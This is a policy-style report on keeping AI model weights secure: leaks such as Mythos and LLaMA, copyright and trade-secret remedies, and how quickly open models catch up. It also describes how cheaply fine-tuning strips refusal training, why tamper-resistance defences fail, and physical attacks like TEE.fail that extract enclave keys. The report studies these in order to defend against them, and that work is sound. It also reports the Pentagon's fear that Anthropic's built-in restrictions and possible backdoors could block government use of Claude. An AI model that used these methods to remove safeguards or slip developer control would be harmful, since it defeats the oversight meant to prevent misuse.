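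*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that one member of the group was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one, and so had legitimate access to some of the company's systems. The group guessed the model's location from information that hackers had stolen from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group used the contractor's credentials and spent their time on harmless tasks like building simple websites. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and there was no sign that the intruders had reached its own systems.

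Despite that headline, neither account suggests that the group had the weights. It had access to a model running on machines where someone else could turn it off. Anthropic could cancel the credentials or move the model, and the requests would have passed through systems that can keep logs. If the same people had copied the weights, they could have kept using the model for as long as they liked and given it to anyone.

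The developer has to notice the intrusion before any of this helps. The group still had access when Bloomberg reported the story, about two weeks after the announcement. Closing an account also can't retrieve the answers the intruders have already collected. If they had spent those two weeks looking for flaws in banking software, they would have kept whatever they found.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. He may well be right, and that is a good reason to prefer a kind of leak that the developer can stop. If each of those companies had instead held the weights, with the same illustrative 2 per cent annual chance of theft as before, the chance of at least one theft in the first year would have been about 55 per cent.

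### What the law can get back

When the weights of the first LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites including GitHub and Hugging Face. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects a website from liability for what its users upload if the site promptly removes infringing material after a complaint. If the uploader objects, the site restores the material after 10 to 14 working days unless the copyright owner sues. Meta's notices removed some copies and links. But people were also sharing the weights through BitTorrent, which transfers files directly between users' computers, so Meta had no central host to complain to.

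Mistral doesn't seem to have tried very hard to get its leaked model back. VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive, Mensch, didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the files and instead left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution".

A takedown notice also requires a copyright, and it is unclear whether anyone owns one in model weights. US copyright protects original work by human authors, and in *Feist v. Rural*, a 1991 case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court held that hard work alone doesn't qualify. Developers spend heavily on training, but that may not earn them a copyright, because the individual numbers in a weights file are calculated by a training procedure rather than chosen by a person.

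Developers can reasonably reply that their engineers made creative choices about the data, architecture and training. They can also argue that weights are part of a computer program, which US law defines broadly enough to include instructions that a computer uses only indirectly. Machine code also comes out of an automated process, and US courts have protected it since the 1980s.

The comparison with machine code is weak because machine code is a translation of something a programmer wrote. The nearest thing to an original text behind the weights is the training data, and other people wrote most of that. European law has a separate right for databases, but it rewards investment in collecting existing data rather than creating new data, so it isn't an obvious fit either. Copyright plainly covers a company's leaked source code, because programmers wrote it.

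Trade secret law suits weights better. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret, whether or not it has a human author, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer can use this law against a customer who breaks the contract, an employee who sells the file, or a buyer who knows the file is stolen. Courts can award damages and order people to stop using the weights.

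But the protection lasts only as long as the secret does. DeCSS, a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs, appeared online in 1999. The industry group that licensed the encryption sued people who had posted the program and got a court order against one of them, Andrew Bunner. In 2004 a California appeals court reversed that order because, by the time the group requested it, the program had probably spread so widely that there was no secret left to protect.

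The law is most useful in the first days after a theft, while only a few identifiable people have the file. It also gives customers who can be sued a strong reason to be careful. It does very little against an anonymous user of a file-sharing network or a foreign intelligence service. The Windows 2000 code was still on the internet after the man who sold it went to prison.

### How long a stolen copy matters

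A developer who can't get the weights back might wait until freely available models are as good as the stolen one, which by several recent estimates will happen soon.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the best open-weight models on 3 December with earlier closed models. On a general index of ability, the first publicly available closed model to match Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had come out 93 days earlier. Kimi is made by the Chinese company Moonshot. For Amazon's Ergo, the best US open-weight model, the gap was 177 days. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the gap at 4.4 months, using data on the length of tasks models can handle. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is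 close to Epoch's.

The gap may be wider than that. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 tests. Open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions, probably because developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not. If so, the private tests better show how well a model handles new problems, although about 110 data points is a small sample.

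What matters to a thief is how long the stolen model stays ahead of anything that people can download. Roughly:

head start = gap − time since the developer released the model

With a four-month gap, a model stolen on its release date gives the thief a four-month head start. The head start shrinks to one month if the model is stolen three months after release, and grows to seven if it is stolen three months before. Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached these scores privately before they released anything, so the published gaps probably understate what a thief could gain from a model still in development. A developer has good reason to be more careful with a partner who gets early access, as Mistral's customer did, than with one who gets last year's model.

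These gaps also describe only the past. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, Kimi was 64 days behind. The gap then grew by a day each day because no better open model came out. On 3 December the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 to Kimi's 337, and nobody could say when an open model would reach 368. Past gaps are a fair guide to future ones only if the few companies that publish leading open models keep doing so at the same pace.

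#### Value and danger

Open models quickly destroy the commercial value of a stolen copy, as they did with Mistral's, because customers compare it with the alternatives. The danger of a stolen copy doesn't depend on other models in the same way. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so six months later, even if it is then far behind the best models.

A stolen model adds no marginal risk once an open model has the same dangerous skills, but a high score on an index of general ability is weak evidence that the open model has them. Companies that publish weights know they can't recall them, which gives them a reason to try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training. If they succeed, an old stolen model could remain the easiest source of a dangerous skill for years after open models have passed it in everything else. Otherwise, the stolen copy does stop adding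 risk, but only because everyone can get the skill from open models.

A head start of a few months may also be all an attacker needs, because an attack only has to succeed once and its results don't disappear when a better model comes out.

How much the danger from a leaked model fades over time probably depends on how quickly defenders can act, and computer security is the hopeful case. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, and Anthropic used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Someone who stole Mythos the following month could have rediscovered the Firefox flaws but couldn't have used them against an up-to-date browser, so keeping the weights safe for even a short time helped. Defences against disease take much longer to develop and distribute, so a few months' delay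 would help less there.

### When the customer fears the developer

Some customers want a copy that the developer can't control, and they worry that the developer still has too much influence over it.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the clearest example. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk and began to remove Claude from its systems. A Pentagon memo warned that Anthropic could disable the model or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that Claude might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) notes that the administration was meanwhile working out how to adopt Mythos for its own defence.

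Two courts reviewed the label under two different laws and reached opposite conclusions. In August the California court found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had backed away from the claim about remote control and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings people can't read.

A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product's design or maintenance, among other things, to disrupt how it works. Judge Gregory Katsas found ample support for the Pentagon's view in the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. He wrote that the Pentagon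 "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to keep it from doing national-security work, as quoted in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* page listed as ongoing in November.

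The two rulings disagree less about the technology than their outcomes suggest. An installed copy of Claude stays the same until the Pentagon replaces it, so Anthropic can't sabotage it during an operation. But the Pentagon wants to replace it. In an April order, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the appeals court noted that the department relies on Anthropic for regular updates. Each update is a new model, with whatever behavior Anthropic has trained into it.

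Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court that the company couldn't alter its tools without the military's permission, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That seems right, since the Pentagon tests each model and can reject it. But the tests can't rule out the unknown restrictions the government worried about, because nobody can yet do that by inspecting or questioning a model. A customer that distrusts an update can keep the old version, but that leaves the old faults unfixed.

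Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in court, makes a version of the objection that doesn't depend on bad faith. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military faces uncertainty whenever a vendor of essential technology reserves control over lawful uses of it. This fairly describes the position of anyone who depends on a single supplier. It is a reason to choose a different supplier, which the California court agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a rather weak reason to treat the supplier as a saboteur.

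Escrow addresses customers' worry about depending on the developer of ordinary software, since they can hire programmers to maintain the product from its source code. Weights alone aren't enough to build the next model, so a customer that holds them still depends on the developer, however secure its copy is.

The Pentagon would also have reason to object to the most obvious remedy for leaks, a mechanism that lets Anthropic switch off a stolen copy of Claude. The same mechanism could let Anthropic switch off the Pentagon's copy, which would create the danger that the Pentagon's memo described and the California court found to be imaginary.

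## How easily a holder can retrain a model for misuse

Once an outside party holds a model's weights, the developer can't repair or recall that copy, and it can't rely on its safeguards either. Filters and monitoring aren't part of the weights, and the holder can cheaply undo the training that teaches the model to refuse. Attempts to make refusal permanent have mostly failed so far. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start works better, but only for some kinds of knowledge.

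### Why refusals come off

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing, and it picks up some knowledge its developer would prefer it not to have. The developer then trains it further, or fine-tunes it, to refuse harmful requests. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier paper that describes fine-tuning as a "wrapper" on top of abilities that rarely change. More fine-tuning can undo the model's training to refuse.

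The weights that make a model refuse are in the same file as the rest, and ordinary training can adjust any of them. Someone who wants a compliant model can use the same kind of training to remove the refusals, and nothing in the file restricts who may do this.

A holder can remove filters and monitoring without retraining the model, because they run outside the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls them trivial to disable. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, British and US agencies compared the hacking skills of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, with those of US closed models whose system-level safeguards were off. Those safeguards are on in the public versions. Anyone who holds a closed model's weights can use it much as the testers did,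 even before retraining it.

### What retraining costs

The best-known early results come from 2023, when Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed the safety training from the largest Llama 2 chat model, which has 70 billion parameters, for less than $200. The retrained model refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests. Meta had reported using about 1.7 million processor-hours to train the underlying model, which would cost $3.4 million at an illustrative $2 an hour, or 17,000 times as much as the retraining.

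In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues got past the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service for less than 20 cents. OpenAI still held the weights, so it could tighten its checks on what customers submitted. In 2024, Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, stripped the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in half an hour on a single processor.

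Those models are now obsolete, but retraining is still cheap. Casper and colleagues estimate that even a model built to resist thousands of training steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) might cost only tens of dollars to retrain. They also count thousands of open-weight language models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Someone who wants such a model can usually download it, but the holder of a closed model has to do the retraining because nobody has published a version with the safeguards disabled.

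A leading model costs more to retrain because it takes more hardware to hold it in memory. If the job needed four of the eight-chip servers that Amazon rents for $39.80 an hour each, for a week, the bill would be about $27,000, or about 0.01% of a $200 million development budget.

### Removing a refusal and adding an ability

Making a model willing to help is different from making it able to help. OpenAI tested both when deciding whether to release gpt-oss, the open-weight models it published in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests, which assumed an attacker who had skilled engineers and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

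Researchers first trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing requests. It then refused almost no unsafe requests and did about as well as before on general tests. Next, they used OpenAI's best training methods to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

The comparison models were three leading open-weight models of the time (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the risk level at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

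The retrained model improved substantially in biology, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had more knowledge or could look up more. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and scored below it on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it matched o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

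The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, none of the models completed an attack without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so refusals weren't hiding any skill that retraining could release. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches, which practice at hacking didn't fix.

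OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded from the results that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI was judging its own product, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with more data or better tools might have got further. They also didn't retrain the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

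The study suggests that a holder can remove refusals almost completely for little money, while adding ability takes expertise and may not work. If so, the danger of a leaked model depends mostly on what it could already do when it leaked. That was reassuring for gpt-oss, which was weaker than o3, but it is much less reassuring for a model like Claude Mythos, which was already so good at finding security flaws that someone who stole its weights wouldn't need to teach it anything.

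### Training a model to resist retraining

In 2024 several research groups tried to build safeguards that would survive fine-tuning. One of the best known, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), by Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues, simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model's weights so that the safeguards survive them. Later that year, Qi and colleagues repeated the tests of TAR and a similar method, making small changes to the tests such as using a different random starting point, and found that the original conclusions no longer held.

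*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. It scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 (useless or refused) to 1 (fully helpful), and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a general knowledge exam. Every model, defended or not, scored 0.74 or higher under at least one attack.

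TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also made the model much less accurate. Before anyone attacked it, the model got about 18 per cent of the exam questions right with TAR, against 45 per cent without it, a drop few customers would accept.

Most of these models were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but larger size doesn't seem to protect a model. In a preliminary test, the same attack brought the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 0.93 and the 8-billion version to 0.83.

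*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen defences against harmful training to explain why so many fail. Some try to stop the training from making progress, while others try to make it ruin the model's general ability, so that the attacker gets a compliant but useless model. In both cases, the developer designs the defence for an attacker who makes limited changes or gives up after a certain amount of training. But a real attacker sees the finished weights first and can then train for as long as it takes.

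Researchers applied six defences against harmful retraining to four models and continued the same harmful training well past the point where earlier tests had stopped. All 72 runs made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.37 on a 0-to-1 scale. In the most aggressive runs on one Llama model, the six defended versions ended up almost exactly as harmful as the undefended one.

The only clear exception was a defence that kept one model's score below 0.07 throughout, although that model was noticeably less capable than the undefended version from the start. In several other runs, the model became more harmful only as its general ability fell, which is a partial success for the defender. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that current defences mostly delay an attacker. Delay helps against a casual thief, but the holder of an isolated copy can train it for months without the developer finding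 out.

Casper and colleagues observe that researchers often report that their defences withstand thousands of training steps or more, but outside testers typically break them within several hundred.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues took a different approach, on the theory that fine-tuning can't quickly teach a model what it never learned in training. They removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the remaining data. A keyword search flagged suspicious documents, and in some versions a small classifier then selected which of them to remove. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. The strictest version removed between 8 and 9 per cent of the documents in the main training stage.

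The filtered models did far worse than an unfiltered one on questions related to biological weapons, but as well on unrelated subjects. More importantly, they withstood 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of further training on the missing material, more than ten times as much as the best earlier defences.

It is unclear how much protection that provides. The attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or roughly $170 at Amazon's price. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is little training in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They hope attackers will instead be held back by the difficulty of finding good training material. The collection used in the study cost more than $200,000 to create, including its test questions, and genuinely dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

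The filtered models could also answer dangerous questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A second defence, called circuit breaking, disrupts a model's processing of harmful subjects and largely stopped this. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passages. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work, also warns that a filtered model may regain abilities through tools such as online search. Someone who can find the right passage can also read it without a model's help, so the greater worry is a model that can find and combine many passages its user wouldn't have understood.

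These models were small, and the tests were multiple-choice questions that measured background knowledge, not the practical skill needed to make a weapon. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives some reason to expect that filtering will work on larger models. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual words and phrases, as well as whole documents, from the training data. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The effect grew with model size, but a trillion-parameter model is more than 500 times larger than any they tested.

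Filtering out only part of the biology data doesn't seem to help. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar closed model trained on the full datasets.

#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The most prominent recent attempt concerns hacking. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

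| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The released Kimi model fails twice as many tasks as the version without the cuts, but the cuts took away only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. An attacker who wanted the missing skill could also download DeepSeek's model, which scores higher than the released Kimi.

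The cuts probably came late in the process. Maier (2026) says in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in the training Moonshot added afterwards. If so, the base had already learned from whatever hacking material K3's original training included. O'Brien and colleagues removed their material before training began, so their evidence of resistance to retraining doesn't carry over to Kimi. The test scores also measure the model as released, and a holder might recover some of the lost skill by retraining it.

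Hacking may be a bad subject for filtering. Knowledge of how to modify a biological virus comes from a fairly small set of specialised documents, but finding a flaw in a program draws on much the same understanding as writing or repairing one, which no developer wants to remove from a coding model. Kimi's score more than doubled between versions despite the cuts, which suggests that general training in programming supplied most of the skill. Casper and colleagues list how to filter for abilities like this, whose harmful and beneficial uses overlap closely, as an open question.

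### Altering code for harm

Someone with a program's source code can alter it for harm too, and removing a restriction is often just as easy. People have stripped copy protection from software for decades.

The harm that removing a restriction can do depends on what the restriction was blocking. Removing the licence check from a copy of Windows gives it no new functions. To make it steal passwords, a programmer has to write that function, fit it into the existing program and test it. Adding a second harmful function, such as spying through the camera, takes more work of the same kind. A capable general model may already be able to write a fraudulent email, explain how to make a poison and attack a server, and one round of retraining can remove its refusals for all three tasks. The person doing the retraining needs to know how to run standard training software but doesn't have to understand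 chemistry or hacking.

Sharing weights and sharing source code are more alike when the holder wants an ability the model lacks. OpenAI's team needed specialists and expensive computing to improve gpt-oss at biology, much as a criminal group needs good programmers to write new malware.

Misusing either model weights or source code also takes less skill than it used to. Coding agents can now do much of the work of retraining a model, which weakens GitHub's point, reasonable in 2024, that few people knew how. They can also write harmful functions for people who can't program. Code is therefore getting easier to misuse mainly because capable models are available, which is one more reason to guard the weights of the best ones.

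### A customer with permission to fine-tune

A bank may want to fine-tune its copy of a model on its own products and forms. The contract can allow this and forbid weakening the safeguards, but both kinds of training use the same weights, chips and software. If the copy is isolated, the developer can't see the bank's training examples or the resulting model.

The bank could also break the safeguards by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless material made models more likely to answer harmful requests, with little loss of general ability. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working after training on ordinary text, while their filtered models did not regain the missing knowledge. A customer that fully complies with its contract may therefore weaken the model's safeguards without realising it. As a precaution, a developer can require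 in the contract that the safety tests be repeated after every round of fine-tuning.

Authorised fine-tuning also makes tampering harder to spot, because both change the file's hash. The customer would have to record the hash of each approved version, and an auditor would have to test how each version behaves.

A developer that vets a customer learns something about the organisation, but much less about each employee. The engineer who runs the authorised fine-tuning has everything needed to fine-tune the model without authorisation, including hardware and software that already work with it. Someone who stole the weights would have to find these elsewhere.

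Insiders at some customers may also have specialised data that outside attackers lack, such as a vaccine laboratory's detailed records of work on viruses or a security company's collection of working attacks. These customers have the best reasons to want a model that knows their subject, but their employees could also do the most harm with it.

A bank doesn't need virology, so a developer could give it a model that never learned any. But the developer has to filter the training data before the main training, and training a second version of a leading model just for such customers would be very expensive. Leaving the material out of the model for everyone would be cheaper. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a closed model could then let trusted users' requests draw on a separate database of sensitive knowledge. If the developer kept the database on its own machines, it could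 withdraw access later, which it can't do with knowledge stored in the weights. An air-gapped laboratory, however, would need its own copy of the database, and an insider could use that copy to retrain the model.

Unless the hardware blocks fine-tuning, the developer must rely on the customer to limit which employees can access the weights and to log every training job. These precautions make misuse riskier for insiders and easier to trace, but they stop working once a thief moves the weights to another machine.

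## Whether encryption and physical custody can keep weights under the developer's control

A customer can copy, leak or retrain a model only if it has access to a readable copy of the weights. To prevent this, a developer could encrypt the weights and allow only an approved program running inside protected hardware to decrypt them. The customer could then run the model in its own building without anyone there being able to read the weights.

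### Using a model without reading it

Nobody can share source code for review this way, because a specialist who checks Windows for backdoors has to read the code and may remember it. A bank that wants a model to summarise contracts needs only the summaries, so its staff don't have to see the weights.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, sets out a design based on this difference. The design has three parties: the model's owner, the people who send the model questions, and the operator of the machines, which may be a cloud company or the customer. None of them has to trust the others with its secrets. One intended use is installing a model on a customer's premises without sharing the weights with the customer.

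The weights still have to be readable somewhere, because the chips calculate with them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged existing methods for calculating with encrypted numbers too immature for large models. Their design decrypts the weights inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected area whose memory even the machine's operating system can't read. The hardware also switches off the debugging tools an administrator might use to watch the program.

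A leading model needs an enclave that covers several accelerators. The 2025 design did not address the connections between accelerators. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips encrypt those connections, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), which describes the weights as protected all the way from the main processor to the accelerators' memory.

Sealing the weights would help prevent retraining as well as theft. If the approved program can only answer questions, the customer can't use it to fine-tune the model. The customer also can't remove a safety filter built into the program, because the altered program wouldn't get the decryption key. A customer with a sealed copy is therefore in much the same position as one using an API. Sealing would probably have prevented the Mistral leak of 2024, since the customer's employee would have had only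 an encrypted file to post.

The design brings back source code inspection. Each party needs to know that the program inside the enclave won't leak that party's secrets, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all of them to be able to read the code. They also recommend a reproducible build, which lets the parties check that the running program was built from that code. The program is a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets and can serve many models without frequent changes. Reviewers can study it line by line.

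The developer can also patch a flaw in the loader, as with any other software, but must then stop giving keys to the old version. Otherwise, an attacker could deliberately run that version and exploit the flaw.

A sealed copy is much less useful to an inspector. A ministry can't examine activations or look for backdoors in weights it can't read, unless the developer approves a program for doing so.

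### From encrypted file to running model

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, published an open standard for sealed delivery called the Weight Custody Manifest. The manifest is a signed document that identifies a set of weights and lists the conditions for unlocking them. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, a post by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, describe how it works. The procedure is close to the one Anthropic and Pattern Labs proposed:

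1. The developer encrypts the weights and delivers the file. Anyone who steals it at this stage has nothing they can run.
2. The developer and a custodian, the organisation that will run the key service, sign the manifest. It lists the hardware required and the "measurements" of the approved programs, which are hashes that identify them.
3. The customer's server starts the program in an enclave. The program asks the key service, known as a key broker, for access, and the broker replies with a challenge that it will accept only once. This prevents anyone from reusing an old reply.
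4. The processor produces an attestation, a signed statement about which hardware and software are running. It includes the challenge, the program's measurement and a temporary public key made for this launch. The manifest may require a similar statement from the accelerator.
5. The broker checks that the signatures trace back to the chip makers, that nobody has revoked the certificates, that the challenge is fresh and that the measurement is on the list. It refuses the request if anything fails to match.
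6. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key. Only the program that made the request can open it, so someone who merely passes on another machine's attestation gets a message they can't read.
7. The program has to renew its permission at set intervals. If it fails to do so, it must stop answering and erase the key.

The measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is safe. Siddique points out that if the parties approve a serving program that can export weights, the attested program will still be able to export them. The check therefore depends on the quality of the earlier code review.

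Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if anyone except the developer controls the key broker, and only software rules protect it, that party could decrypt the weights. They consider three places to run it: the developer's account with a cloud company, a machine the developer owns, and the enclave itself. The cloud account is the most convenient, but an intruder who took it over could grant themselves access by editing a policy. A machine the developer owns avoids this risk but requires an outside network connection and some difficult engineering.

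Under RAND's guidance, the most dangerous models effectively require the third option. RAND defines five security levels for weights, and the top two are meant to withstand groups ranging from state-sponsored hackers to the most capable governments. At those levels, the encryption key must be created and kept inside the enclave, the enclave must resist physical attacks, and someone must audit and sign its code in advance.

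#### What OPAQUE's demonstration leaves open

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 accelerator and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration instead runs the broker and the supposedly protected program as one ordinary process, with made-up attestations and a placeholder key.

In Siddique's demonstration, the broker released the placeholder for an approved measurement and withheld it for an altered one. The demonstration loaded no weights and used no enclave. All 91 checks in the standard's test suite passed, but they use artificial certificates and skip the accelerator's cryptography. Siddique describes the run as a self-test rather than independent certification, and adds that a program's record of erasing a key doesn't prove that the key has left memory.

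The tests are good evidence that the broker's rules work as written. They don't show whether secrets on a particular server are safe from its owner, and neither do OPAQUE's tests in the cloud, because Microsoft and Google controlled the machines.

### A guarded laboratory and a locked server

In May 2025 someone from OpenAI arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the United States designs nuclear weapons, with armed guards and locked metal briefcases. The cases held the weights of o3, then a leading reasoning model, according to Joshua Keating's Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The weights were for Venado, a supercomputer not connected to the wider internet. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by late August Venado was on a classified network and running o3 for national-security research. Scientists at the Sandia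 and Lawrence Livermore laboratories use it too.

Neither account mentions encrypting the weights or using attestation to check the machine, though OpenAI may have done both without publicising it. On the public evidence, OpenAI relies on the laboratory's guards, vetted staff and closed network to protect o3. Ordinary users see only the model's answers, but the people who administer Venado could presumably copy the weights. OpenAI therefore has to assume that the laboratory is honest and can control its employees.

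Even a nuclear weapons laboratory, which is about as well guarded as a host can be, can lose track of hard drives. In 2000, two containing nuclear weapons data went missing from a vault at Los Alamos and turned up weeks later behind a photocopier.

Google, which sells its Gemini models for use on customers' premises, relies much more on hardware. The version that stays connected to Google runs only on a Dell server with eight H200 accelerators, in an exact configuration that Google Cloud certifies. The customer buys the server, gives Google its identifying details and lets a Google technician install the software. The model then runs in "confidential virtual machines", which are enclaves large enough to hold a whole operating system. They need a constant internet connection so that Google can keep checking them. If the connection is down for more than 30 minutes, they shut down until it returns.

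The documentation for the connected version lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter model from 2025. Google therefore risks less with this product than it would by sending out its newest and strongest model.

Cirrascale, a cloud company, offers a fully air-gapped version of Gemini, either in its own data centres or at the customer's site. In VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, says the model exists only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. Tampering turns the machine off and leaves a marker, and the customer then has to return the machine to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. A customer that can never connect its server gets a new model by swapping the server for another one.

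These descriptions come from a seller, and Cirrascale (2026) doesn't mention volatile memory in its announcement. Google's certified server has six 15.36 TB drives for the virtual machines' data. Both accounts could be true if the drives hold encrypted weights and only the readable copy is lost when the power goes off.

| | o3 at Los Alamos | Gemini, connected | Gemini, air-gapped |
|---|---|---|---|
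| Where the server is | A US weapons laboratory | The customer's site | The customer's site or Cirrascale's |
| Main known protection | Guards, vetted staff, closed network | Confidential computing, constant checks by Google | Confidential computing, shutdown after tampering |
| How the developer could stop the model | By asking the laboratory | By refusing the checks | By getting the server back |
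| What the developer assumes about the host | It is honest and can control its staff | It won't defeat the chips | It won't defeat the chips, and will return the server |

### When the host can open the machine

VentureBeat's article describes the Gemini server as a vault that protects the weights even from someone who physically possesses the server. The processor makers promise less. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of confidential computing, explains that the design assumes that whoever houses the hardware won't attack the chips physically.

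In a cloud data centre, the developer trusts a large cloud company not to open the server and attack its chips, even though it distrusts the software the company uses to manage the server. That is a fairly safe assumption. On a customer's premises, the developer would have to place the same trust in the customer, the party it encrypted the weights to guard against.

In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's enclaves by attaching a device to a server's memory, an attack they called *TEE.fail*. The equipment cost less than $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025). They sometimes obtained the keys used to sign attestations, from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. With those keys, they could also defeat Nvidia's protections and run AI programs outside any enclave. Two other physical attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap,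 had become public weeks earlier.

One of the processors they attacked was a fifth-generation Intel Xeon, the generation Google specifies for its Gemini server. The attack may not work against Google's product, which may have other defences, such as the tamper response Driggers described. But the attack makes the claim about physical possession hard to accept without an independent test.

An update can't fully solve the problem. *TEE Anchor* (2026) attributes both TEE.fail and Battering RAM largely to the way current processors encrypt memory, which only a hardware change can fix. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD planned to release a fix for TEE.fail. Servers that customers already own will therefore probably stay vulnerable for as long as they are used.

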